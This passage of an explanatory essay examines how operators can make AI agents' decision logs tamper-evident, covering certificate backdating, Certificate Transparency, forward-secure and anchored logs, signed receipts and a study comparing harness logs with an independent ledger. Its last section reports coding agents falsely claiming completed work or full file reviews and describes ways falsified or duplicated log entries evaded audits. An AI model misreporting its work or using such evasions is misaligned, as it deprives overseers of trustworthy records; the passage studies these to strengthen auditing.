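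Chrome has since moved away from relying on the CA's own date. When Google (2024) stopped trusting new certificates from the CA Entrust, it used a rule called SCTNotAfter, which goes by the date of the earliest log receipt. Google later applied the same rule to Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

### The same weakness in a decision log

WoSign signed the certificates with its own key, and the signatures were valid. Only the date was false. WoSign alone controlled that date, and browsers accepted it without checking. Guarding the key more closely would help against theft, but it would not have stopped WoSign from entering a false date.

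An operator that signs its own decision log could backdate records in the same way. Suppose the shop introduces a rule on 1 March that a manager must approve refunds above 400 dollars, and the auditor's software applies the rule to every record dated 1 March or later. On 3 March the agent refunds 450 dollars without approval. The operator dates the record 28 February and signs it, so the software doesn't apply the rule to it. The payment processor's records would show the refund's real date. But if the agent had refused a refund, no money would have moved, and the operator might hold the only detailed record of when the agent decided.

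An auditor could look for statistical oddities as Mozilla did, but would lack some of Mozilla's best clues. AI agents work at night and on Sundays, so strange hours are weak evidence of false dates. WoSign put many certificates on one day, whereas a more careful operator would spread its false dates out. Mozilla could also study public archives of WoSign's certificates, while an operator may control which records an auditor sees. A mismatch between format and date, as in the Tyro certificates, is a more promising clue. If the shop's logging software changed its record format on 2 March, an auditor should question a record in the new format dated 28 February.

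### How Certificate Transparency works

The public logs used to catch WoSign are part of Certificate Transparency, which Google invented. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe its second version in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Before issuing a certificate, the CA can send a log a signed precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate except for the log's receipts. The CA is answerable for an improper precertificate even if it never issues the certificate. The log returns a receipt, called an SCT, containing the time and the log's signature. The CA embeds the SCT and signs the final certificate, and browsers can reject certificates that lack one. This process comes close to creating a pre-action custody record, where the action is issuing the certificate.

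An embedded SCT also sets an earliest possible time for the final signature, as the beacon value did for the refund record. But it is harder to abuse than a beacon value, because the log signs the time together with the certificate's contents, and an honestly run log will not issue an SCT with an old timestamp for a new certificate.

If the CA leaves the SCT out, the log entry is much weaker evidence of when the certificate was issued. WoSign later uploaded all its 2015 certificates to public logs, but an upload shows only that a certificate existed by then, so it can't distinguish a backdated certificate from an honest one. The log is no help with a certificate that nobody submits. Browsers can address this by refusing unlogged certificates, which gives CAs a strong reason to log them. DigiCert, another CA, began logging all its public website certificates, including test certificates, in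 June 2026, citing Chrome's rules.

An SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Encryption Consulting gives this limit as 24 hours under the first version of the protocol. The version of the log that readers see may also be up to one merge delay old, so a bad certificate could be in use for 48 hours before anyone can find it there.

To let outsiders check the promise, the log hashes its entries together in pairs, much as the timestamping service of Bayer and his co-authors did. At intervals it signs a "tree head", which states the number of entries, the time and the single hash at the top, called the root. Take a log with seven entries. Let *c* and *d* be the hashes of the third and fourth entries, *g* the combined hash of the first two, and *l* the combined hash of the last three. Leaving out some marker bytes, the root is

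$$R_7 = H(k \,\|\, l), \qquad k = H(g \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d))$$

The log supplies *c*, *g* and *l* as an inclusion proof for the fourth entry. Anyone who has the entry can compute *d*, work up to the root and compare it with the signed tree head. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. When the log had four entries, its root was *k*. A reader who kept *k* needs only *l* to compute the new root. If someone had altered, deleted or inserted anything among the first four entries, combining the old *k* with *l* would not produce the new root.

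### Backdating by the log itself

Neither proof shows whether the times in the entries are true. Entries need not be in strict chronological order, so a log operator colluding with a CA could add an entry on 10 June and stamp it 1 June, and both proofs would still work. The limit on merge delay makes the backdating detectable. If the limit is 24 hours, an entry accepted on 1 June should have been in the log by 2 June. Anyone who kept the tree head from 5 June, when the log had, say, 1,000 entries, can see that the new entry comes after number 1,000. The log's signatures then prove that the operator either missed the deadline or falsified the time.

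Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, describes auditing logs because a CA now has a motive to get a friendly log to backdate an SCT, since Chrome uses the earliest SCT to cut off untrustworthy CAs. Ayer had found neighbouring log entries whose timestamps were out of order by more than the merge delay. The log's operator replied that it had broken no promise because it had never sent out SCTs for those entries. Ayer argued that the signed tree head should be enough proof, because a log helping a CA to cheat would be unlikely to give the incriminating SCT to an outsider. However, Ayer considered this violation too minor to justify rejecting the log.

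Backdating within the merge delay escapes this check. A day rarely matters for certificates, but it would be far too long for the refund. A log with a 24-hour merge delay could accept the record at 20:00 and stamp it 14:02:12, three seconds before the payment, without contradicting anything it had signed. In a reply to Ayer, Philippe Boneff pointed out that some logs add the entry before they return the SCT. If readers can enforce that order, a false time has to be later than the last tree head that someone outside the log has kept.

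### Split histories and outside witnesses

A dishonest log operator can also show different histories to different readers. Suppose the shop runs a public log of its agent's decisions. It shows the auditor a tree in which entry 4 records a refused refund, and the customer a tree in which entry 4 records a permitted one. Each tree has its own signed root, and each reader receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither can detect the deception alone. Laurie and colleagues accept that their auditing methods can fail in this way and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

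The two readers can detect the deception by comparing tree heads. If the log has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, its operator cannot disown the evidence. Laurie and colleagues call such comparison "gossip" but leave its design to others. An outside party, called a witness, could regularly collect tree heads and compare them with what others received. It needs only the root, the time and the number of entries, so it never has to see the refund records. This would suit an operator that can't publish its customers' data, although a witness that sees only hashes cannot tell whether a record is true.

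Chrome runs a monitor that checks whether certificates are included in CT logs and whether the logs' trees are consistent (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). If a log shows the monitor one history and a victim another, the monitor will detect the difference only if it also receives the history shown to the victim.

Witnesses and logs also have to be independent of the party they check. WoSign ran its own certificate log. Mozilla's proposed terms for letting WoSign and StartCom return would have required them to embed receipts in every certificate and to use at least one log run by Google and another that neither WoSign nor StartCom controlled.

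## Stolen keys and broken algorithms: how a signed log can be rewritten later

WoSign's own staff put false dates on its certificates. A thief who copies an operator's key can falsify a decision log in much the same way, and the operator may not notice. Suppose the shop signs all of a year's records with one private key. In November an intruder breaks into its server, copies the key, changes a refund record from March, recomputes the hash chain from that entry onward and signs the result. Verifying a signature doesn't check when it was made, so the November signatures pass just as the originals did in March.

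Revoking the key, or announcing that nobody should trust it any longer, casts doubt on the genuine records from March as well as the forged ones. A dishonest operator could even claim a theft to disown a genuine record. To tell genuine records from forged ones, an auditor needs outside evidence that a record existed before the theft. In the refund example, an outsider held the record's fingerprint by time T, which provides that evidence if T is earlier than the theft.

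Researchers who rely on logs often assume that the records or the signing keys are secure. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on detectors that search a computer's audit records for intrusions. In 28, the authors trusted the collected records or put tampering out of scope, and none of the 38 said which conclusions would survive forged or deleted records. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for dividing the blame after an accident that involves several AI agents, robots and people. Their proofs allow keyholders to behave maliciously in any way but assume that nobody steals a signing key. They state this assumption openly, but if a thief signed a message, the system would attribute it to the key's owner.

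### Replacing and erasing keys

The usual remedy is to replace the key often and destroy each old one, so that a thief finds only the current key. Cryptographers call this forward security. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, apply it to a machine that keeps a log and contacts a trusted machine only now and then. The two machines start with a shared secret key $A_0$. For entry *j*, the logging machine extends a hash chain to a new value $Y_j$ and computes

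$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(\text{"Increment Hash"}, A_j)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only someone with the same secret key can compute or check. Once the machine has $A_{j+1}$, it overwrites $A_j$ and keeps no copy.

Say the refund is entry 3 and an intruder takes over after entry 5, when the machine holds $A_6$. The intruder can hash $A_6$ to get $A_7$, and so on, and forge convincing new entries. But changing entry 3 requires $A_3$, and it's infeasible to run the hash function backwards to get it from $A_6$. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can compute $A_3$ in three steps and check the tag. Each entry's encryption key also comes from its $A_j$, so the intruder can't read the old entries either.

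In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) guarantee that an intruder cannot read entries written before the break-in and cannot alter or destroy them without detection. Entries written afterwards have no protection. Entry 5 is also exposed if the intruder arrives after the machine has written it but before the machine has replaced $A_5$.

The method cannot prevent deletions, and it reveals them only when the trusted machine next checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted machine doesn't need their method, because it can send each entry there immediately. An AI agent that calls online services usually has such a connection, so its operator can often do this instead.

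The guarantee depends on the machine really erasing its old keys, which is hard because a backup from Monday may still contain Monday's key. It also fails if the operator keeps a copy of $A_0$, since the operator can then derive every later key and rewrite the whole log at any time. Forward security is therefore good protection against intruders, but it protects against the operator only if the operator kept no such copy. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, records Kelsey's later warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". The method does not help if an agent's record was false from the start.

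The trusted machine could also forge entries, since it can compute every key. A court would have to believe that it had not. Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, which lets an auditor check the log without holding a key that could forge it.

### Sealed logs in Linux

Most Linux systems have a logging service called journald, part of the systemd package. Since 2012 it has offered an optional form of forward security called sealing. Journald changes the key at fixed intervals, every 15 minutes by default, rather than after each entry. Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that journald can derive a newer key from an older one but not the reverse. This causes trouble if someone sets the clock back, because journald no longer has the key for the earlier period.

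If the periods start on the quarter hour, the key that covers the 14:02:15 refund stays in use until 14:15, so an intruder who breaks in at 14:10 can still rewrite the refund record. An intruder who breaks in at 14:20 should find only the key for the period that began at 14:15 and the means to derive later keys. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine and can use it to compute the key for any period directly, which helps because a year contains 35,040 periods.

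For more than a decade, journald's sealing did not provide this protection. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues reported three flaws that had been present since 2012. The most serious let an intruder forge entries for any past time without the verification tool reporting a problem, because the tool did not fully check that each entry's time matched the period of the key that sealed it. Another let an intruder cut entries off the end of a log, and the third let an intruder hide chosen entries from anyone who viewed the log through a filter.

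The flaws were in how journald used the keys and checked the results, not in the method of generating keys, which already had a published security analysis. The only guarantee in journald's documentation was that sealing could protect log files from "unnoticed alteration", so Dörre and Ottenhues wrote a precise definition. In it, an attacker chooses which messages go into the log, breaks in at some point and receives everything the logging machine holds. The attacker wins by producing a log that passes verification but displays different messages for the periods that ended before the break-in. They showed that an attacker could win against the original design, then proved that nobody can win against their corrected design without breaking the underlying authentication codes. Their model leaves out the detailed structure of the log files, so the proof doesn't cover the filter flaw.

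Dörre and Ottenhues wrote to the systemd maintainers in January 2023. The maintainers replied in February that they were investigating, and stopped responding in March without having acknowledged any vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the US vulnerability database's entry for the filter flaw, labels it "Disputed" and cites a reported reply from the vendor denying that any of the findings was a vulnerability. The maintainers gave no reasons for disputing the findings. Even so, they accepted patches for the other two flaws that autumn and released them in systemd 255 in December 2023. The patch they accepted for the truncation flaw is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues had recommended, and leaves a narrow gap around restarts of the logging service. The documentation's promise was so loose that people could easily disagree about what counted as breaking it, but the merged patches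 suggest that the maintainers thought at least two of the criticisms had merit.

The version of the verification tool matters as much to an auditor as the log does. The patch for the forgery flaw only adds a check, and journald had always sealed its own entries correctly. An auditor can therefore run a newer tool on an older log and get useful results. The patch for truncation also changes what the logging service writes, so it helps less with existing logs.

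A 15-minute period gives an intruder plenty of time to break in and erase the traces. Newer systems replace the key after every entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Nitro, which tags each entry as soon as the system creates it. By the time an intruder has full control, the system has already overwritten the keys that protect the evidence of the attack. An earlier design stored all its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder could delete recent entries and present an old tag as the current one. Nitro encrypts its stored tags. In stress tests, Nitro lost almost no entries, while the comparison systems lost between 31% and 98%. Those losses came from overload, not tampering, but they still mean that a refund record an auditor needs may be missing.

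### What an intruder can rewrite between anchors

An operator can also protect the past by sending fingerprints of the log to someone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* groups an agent's events into batches, hashes each batch in pairs down to a single root $M_t$, and links it to the previous batch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

The software then posts the 32-byte root $R_t$ to a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. If an intruder later rewrites an anchored event, the new root will differ from the posted one. Stealing the key that posts the anchors gives the intruder little help in rewriting past events, because if two anchors have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

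What remains exposed is everything since the last anchor. With *N* events in a batch and an average of Δ seconds between events, the longest exposed window is

$$W = N \times \Delta$$

Suppose the shop's agents log one event per second and the software posts an anchor after every 100 events, so *W* is 100 seconds. Anchors go out at 14:01:40 and 14:03:20, and the refund at 14:02:15 falls between them. An intruder who takes over at 14:03:00 can rewrite the last 80 seconds of the log, including the refund. An intruder who takes over at 14:03:30 can rewrite only the last ten seconds, which don't include the refund. An intruder who takes over at a random moment can rewrite 50 seconds on average. The blockchain also needs some time to confirm each anchor, which adds a little to all these figures.

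Smaller batches shorten the window but cost more. These are the projected costs in *Agent Flight Recorder* of anchoring 100,000 events, or about 28 hours of activity at one event per second:

| Events per anchor | Longest exposed window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper layer-2 network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

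A layer-2 network collects many transactions and settles them together on Ethereum. The computing effort per anchor comes from 100 transactions on a test network, but the prices are assumptions and will change. The windows also assume a steady flow of events. If the shop's agents log only one event every five minutes overnight, a batch of 100 takes more than eight hours to fill. An operator could avoid this by anchoring after a fixed time, even if the batch isn't full.

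A short window limits rewriting but doesn't establish precedence. The anchor at 14:03:20 still came 65 seconds after the refund.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested tampering at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final entry each time. Batch roots also detected changes to the final entry, but only anchors detected a log with split histories. Full detection assumes that the verifier has some evidence the intruder could not alter. An intruder who controls the server can rebuild any root stored only there, and the paper acknowledges that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires copies kept elsewhere.

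The median event took about 48 microseconds to record. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software had to sign an anchor. The experiments did not include a timestamp authority, which the paper acknowledges may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one in advance. The case for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations are already in dispute and neither trusts any particular third party.

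Two of the limits described in the paper concern timing. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps acting and the exposed window grows until the connection returns. An operator can also delay its anchors on purpose, which would give the shop time to change its record of the refund. Someone outside would have to watch for late anchors and ask about them. If the operator loses the events themselves, the anchor proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

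### Receipts signed by the receiving service

With both sealing and anchoring, the operator's own machine writes the log, so an intruder there controls every later entry. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service an agent calls signs the record instead. For the refund, the payment processor would sign a receipt containing the type of action, fingerprints of the request and the reply, the result and the time. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then submit it to a public log similar to those for certificates. The processor takes the owner's encryption key from the signed token that authorises the agent, so an intruder can't substitute a different key. An intruder on the shop's server can't forge a receipt either, because the signing key isn't there.

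The processor's key may still be stolen, so Sello relies on the time at which the public log records each receipt. After a theft, the processor publishes a revocation time, and owners reject any receipt signed with the old key that entered the log at or after that time. Owners ignore the date inside the receipt because a thief could write any date there.

Suppose a thief copies the processor's key at 09:00 on Tuesday and the processor revokes it from 15:00 on Wednesday. The genuine receipt for Monday's refund entered the log on Monday and remains valid. If the thief submits a forged receipt on Thursday and dates it Monday, owners will reject it because it entered the log after the revocation. But they will accept a forgery that entered the log at noon on Tuesday. The processor could move the revocation time back to 09:00 on Tuesday, but that would also discard 30 hours of genuine receipts.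 An auditor might do better to look for receipts dated much earlier than their log entries, though a thief can avoid this check by forging only current events. Owners may also rely on a copy of the key list that is up to 24 hours old, which further delays the revocation's effect.

Chrome's SCTNotAfter rule is at least very similar to basing revocation on the log's time, an idea Figuera believes is new among transparency logs. Chrome has used the rule against real certificate authorities, which is some evidence that the idea works in practice.

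On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Checking receipts in large batches took about 0.32 milliseconds each, so an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so it did not measure network delays. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps the agent fast, but the log's timestamp then comes after the action, so a receipt is good evidence that the refund happened but doesn't show that anyone authorised it beforehand.

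Figuera acknowledges other limits. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, so the owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. A service can collude with the operator. A log can return ten genuine receipts and withhold ten more, and the ten it returns will still pass every check. An owner who loses the decryption key can never read the old receipts again. The most serious practical problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

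### When an algorithm weakens

Someone who finds a serious enough weakness in a signature algorithm can forge the signature of anyone who ever used it, with any date, without stealing a key.

Suppose the shop signed a refund record in 2026 with algorithm A, and forging A's signatures becomes possible in 2029. An auditor who receives only the record and its signature in 2030 can't tell whether they were made in 2026 or last week. If a timestamp authority had stamped both in 2026 with an algorithm that is still sound, the auditor would know that the signature was made before forgery became possible, so it must have come from someone who held the shop's key.

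Timestamps are usually signatures as well, so they age too. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta had already proposed in 1992 that owners renew them, by stamping the old timestamp again before its algorithm fails. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007 for long-term evidence, lays down a procedure. In simplified form, with *r* for the record,

$$T_1 = \text{Sign}_A(H(r),\, t_1), \qquad T_2 = \text{Sign}_B(H(T_1),\, t_2)$$

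An auditor checks the chain from the newest end. $T_2$ uses a sound algorithm B, so $T_1$ existed by time $t_2$. If nobody could forge signatures with A at that time, $T_1$ is genuine, so the record existed by $t_1$. Otherwise $T_1$ may be forged, and the chain doesn't prove that the record existed by $t_1$.

A weakening hash function calls for more work. Stamping the old token again is not enough, because someone may be able to produce a different record with the same old fingerprint. The new timestamp has to cover a fresh fingerprint of the record itself, made with a stronger function $H'$:

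$$T_2 = \text{Sign}_B(H'(r,\, T_1),\, t_2)$$

This requires the original records, so a custodian that holds only fingerprints can't do it alone. It also has to happen early, because attackers usually learn to create two documents of their own choosing with the same fingerprint well before they can match an existing document. An operator who can create such a pair could prepare a permission and a refusal, stamp their shared fingerprint once, and decide later which to produce.

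When only the signature algorithm is at risk, the shop can renew protection for a whole year of records by timestamping the latest root of its hashed log, because that root depends on every entry. But renewal only preserves the date a record already has. If the shop first has its 2026 records timestamped in March 2027, it can show only that they existed by then.

This problem became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first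 half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and critical systems earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that these findings were behind a warning from the US National Security Agency a few days before, and that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to cryptographic research.

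The statement doesn't name an algorithm, so operators can't tell which signatures in their logs are at risk. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the problem affects public-key methods, which include most digital signatures, because the standards replace those methods. One of the standards builds its signatures from hash functions such as SHA-256, and according to the statement the standards are unaffected, so hash chains are probably in less danger than the signatures on them. This is only an inference, and the companies may have good reasons for withholding details that could help attackers.

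The statement also leaves the date of the first possible forgery uncertain. The weaknesses have always existed, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. The renewal argument holds only if $t_2$ comes before anyone could forge, whether or not the public knew. An operator that waits for the names of the algorithms before renewing its timestamps could find that a court no longer accepts the old timestamps.

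Some of the designs described here would need changes beyond new timestamps. Journald's sealing relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and an intruder who could factor the number in its key generator could work backwards from the current key to earlier ones. Sello signs and encrypts receipts with elliptic-curve methods, which the post-quantum standards are also meant to replace. New timestamps could preserve its signatures' value as evidence, but nothing similar exists for secrecy. The encrypted receipts are in a public log, so anyone who has copied them could read them if the encryption fails.

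Moving to newer algorithms doesn't end the need to renew timestamps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but an operator that re-signs its logs in 2027 should still keep the original records and expect to renew the timestamps again.

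## Hearsay: agent records that were false when written

Replacing keys, anchoring logs and renewing timestamps protect a record after someone has written it. They don't help if the record was false to begin with, a problem that designers of secure logs often set aside. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, assumes that events are "recorded honestly at capture time". This is a large assumption for AI agents, because the harness, the software that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually writes the only record of what the agent did. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of agents, objects that such a record "is produced by the suspects".

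Agents do misdescribe their own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In another case they examined, an agent said its fix ensured that the database tables existed, but its routine discarded every command that would have created them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects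 about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at everything.

Both teams caught these false claims by comparing what the agent said with a log of what it did. The harness's log is a useful second record because the model doesn't normally control what goes into it. But nobody checks the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigate what happens when the harness's log is wrong, and conclude that a record becomes evidence only when a second party has written its own account of the same events. Their conclusion is the strongest challenge to the view that timing is what matters.

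### A false log that verifies

Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding harness, to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, it omitted the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had never produced, with a claim that the agent had re-run the whole test suite and every test had passed. A hash chain over aider's log necessarily verified in all 28 runs, because it covered whatever aider wrote.

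Earlier recording wouldn't have helped. If aider had sent each entry to an outside custodian as soon as it wrote it, the custodian would have received the invented paragraph and issued an accurate receipt for it. Early recording works by depriving the writer of hindsight, as it did with stock options, but a writer can tell in advance that "every test passes" will be useful to have on file. The shop's harness could likewise add "customer's identity confirmed" to every refund record, whether or not it was true. If it was false, a custodian who received the record at 14:02:12, three seconds before the payment, would still preserve it exactly as written.

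The test shows that a harness can falsify its logs, but the researchers had to make it do so, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Gaps that nobody planned

The same study also found faulty logs that no one had tampered with. In 28 runs of SWE-agent, another coding harness, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved log. The gaps affected 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they included an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent returned each rejection to the model but logged neither the call nor the rejection.

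Since SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, their absence hid little that had happened outside the conversation. An auditor might still want to know about them. For example, if the shop's agent tried to refund 4,500 dollars and the harness blocked the call only because of its format, the attempt would be worth investigating.

Dai and colleagues reviewed 395 unaltered logs and judged that 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote only 90 of the 395 logs but 31 of the 33 flawed ones, so the problem is mostly a defect in one product. Its developers had presumably not noticed the defect, and they could not have detected it from the log alone.

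An outsider could find such gaps by checking the log against another record, so the team examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to see whether any made this possible. None kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a partial version, such as an append-only audit log. On a separate scale for session records, fourteen either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

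Language models did this reading, three times for each question, and had to cite lines of code. A model from a different vendor repeated the exercise and also found no framework that qualified. People re-checked other parts of the audit but not this one, and agreed with the models on 26 of 33 judgements, slightly below the team's target. The result covers only software with public source code, mostly coding agents, and excludes Claude Code. Banks and payment companies may well keep better records. Dai and colleagues think frameworks fall short because of incentives rather than difficulty, since developers build what the people present at a run ask for, and the auditor arrives later.

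### What a reader can learn from one log

The main experiment measured how much a careful reader could learn from the harness's log. Five harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, for 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight of the tasks recreated faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway, and the other six came from SWE-bench, a standard collection of software bugs. The team repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and later did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. Three models and a panel of people then read logs and answered questions about them. Whenever a model quoted a passage as evidence, a script identified who had written it.

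Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault in the original program in 91% of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When given only the final code, none of these readers named it more than 17% of the time. A group of five people got 11 of 14 right by majority vote.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 described 87% of the passages it quoted as corroborated, meaning they rested on something other than the agent's own statements. By the script's count, 69% were. DeepSeek overstated its share by 46 percentage points and Gemini by 55. Even the corroborated passages were mostly tool output that the harness had copied into its own log. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness hadn't written, and all of it was in two files the researchers supplied: the failing test's output from before the run and the final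 changes to the code.

To test whether readers would notice tampering, the researchers deleted, rewrote or invented one entry in copies of 115 logs. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to their results, assuming that one log in ten has been altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Chance that a flagged log is altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 51% |
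| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 18% |
| People, by majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% | 30% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the genuine logs. Claude's figure comes from edits that were unusually hard for Claude Sonnet 5 in particular, because the team had refined them until that model could no longer reliably pick the altered copy from a pair.

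A stronger model would probably notice more of the edits that leave traces, but not more of the omissions. When the researchers asked Claude whether the modified aider's logs were faithful, it objected to all 14 invented paragraphs because the logs contained no test output to support them. It also objected to 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, so it barely distinguished the two. This fits the proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a party's own entries cannot show that nothing is missing.

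### A second ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record of each run in a separate ledger. A proxy relayed all traffic between the harness and the model and copied the messages into the ledger. Other software added records of the processes the harness started and the files it wrote, and copied in the harness's own log as it grew. These programs had permission to add rows to the ledger but not to change or delete them, and an outside authority timestamped the ledger's latest hash.

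An auditor compares the two records in both directions. Let *W* be the set of messages and tool calls that the ledger recorded, and *R* the set in the harness's log. Then

$$\text{left out} = W \setminus R, \qquad \text{added} = R \setminus W$$

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose the model calls for a refund of 450 dollars and the harness logs a call for 45. The call for 450 turns up among the entries left out and the call for 45 among those added.

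In the write-time test, the first comparison found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented paragraphs. Neither flagged any of the 28 honest aider logs. The team got the same counts when it repeated the test with the harness restricted to reaching the network through the proxy.

The GPT-5.5 runs were a harder test because the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of those logs existed. The comparisons caught 64 of the 66 altered copies the researchers made and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. When the researchers compared logs with the ledger of a different run of the same task, all 190 mismatched pairs failed, so the lack of false alarms was not simply due to lenient rules.

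That zero covers only the search for added entries. The search for omitted entries flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, all from SWE-agent and all because tool calls really were missing. It is fair not to call these false alarms, but an auditor would still have to investigate each one and might not be able to tell at first whether a bug or a cover-up was responsible.

An earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, covering all five harnesses, caught 109 of 115 altered logs. Harnesses write some entries that they never send to the model, such as the last tool output before a run ends, so the search for added entries needs a list of exemptions. With only the exemptions named in advance, the search would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The team added more exemptions after reading these logs, which cut the false alarms to four, and a later amendment cut them to one. The researchers disclose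 this, but it is the same weakness as choosing a trial's outcomes after seeing the data, so the GPT-5.5 result is more convincing.

The team later ran the two remaining harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the frozen rules and caught 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms among the added entries. The count of 52 reflects a correction made afterwards, because the preregistered scoring script misread one harness's database and found only three of its eight deletions. A corrected reading found all eight.

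The second ledger added little overhead. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each call, and on the GPT-5.5 runs the ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs. Instead of a proxy, *AgentSight* (2025) uses an observer in the operating system's kernel, where it can read an agent's encrypted traffic and follow its system calls.

### What the ledger missed and whom it trusts

Two alterations went undetected in the main GPT-5.5 test. One changed a test result from FAILED to PASSED in the last tool output of a run. The harness had never sent that output to the model, so the proxy had no copy, and an exemption covered it. The other deleted an entry near the start of a log.

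The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger's contents and had it try to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that contained new text failed. The other 35 reused something the model had actually said, and all of them passed. The comparison checked only whether an entry had a match, not how many times the event had happened. If the shop's agent refunded 450 dollars once, a log with two identical refund calls would pass. A repaired rule, which mostly allows each ledger entry to match only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

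A harness can also give the same false information to the model and to its log, so that the log and the proxy's copy agree. Correspondence, or agreement between two records about what happened, is weak evidence when both come from the same false source. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying a harness to turn a failed test into a passed one before the result reached either the model or the log. The change took effect in 11 of 14 runs. The ledger also held each program's exit code, the number it returns to the operating system when it finishes. These codes exposed the falsification in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary ones. The second record therefore has to come from a source close to the event. For a refund, that means the payment processor, perhaps with signed receipts of the kind Figuera proposes.

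For the same reason, the proxy can show that a model claimed success but not that the claim was true. Giving readers the ledger changed the rate at which they named the fault by about two points at most, but it improved the evidence behind their answers. The share of quotations from material that the harness had not written rose by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 5 for each of the other two models.

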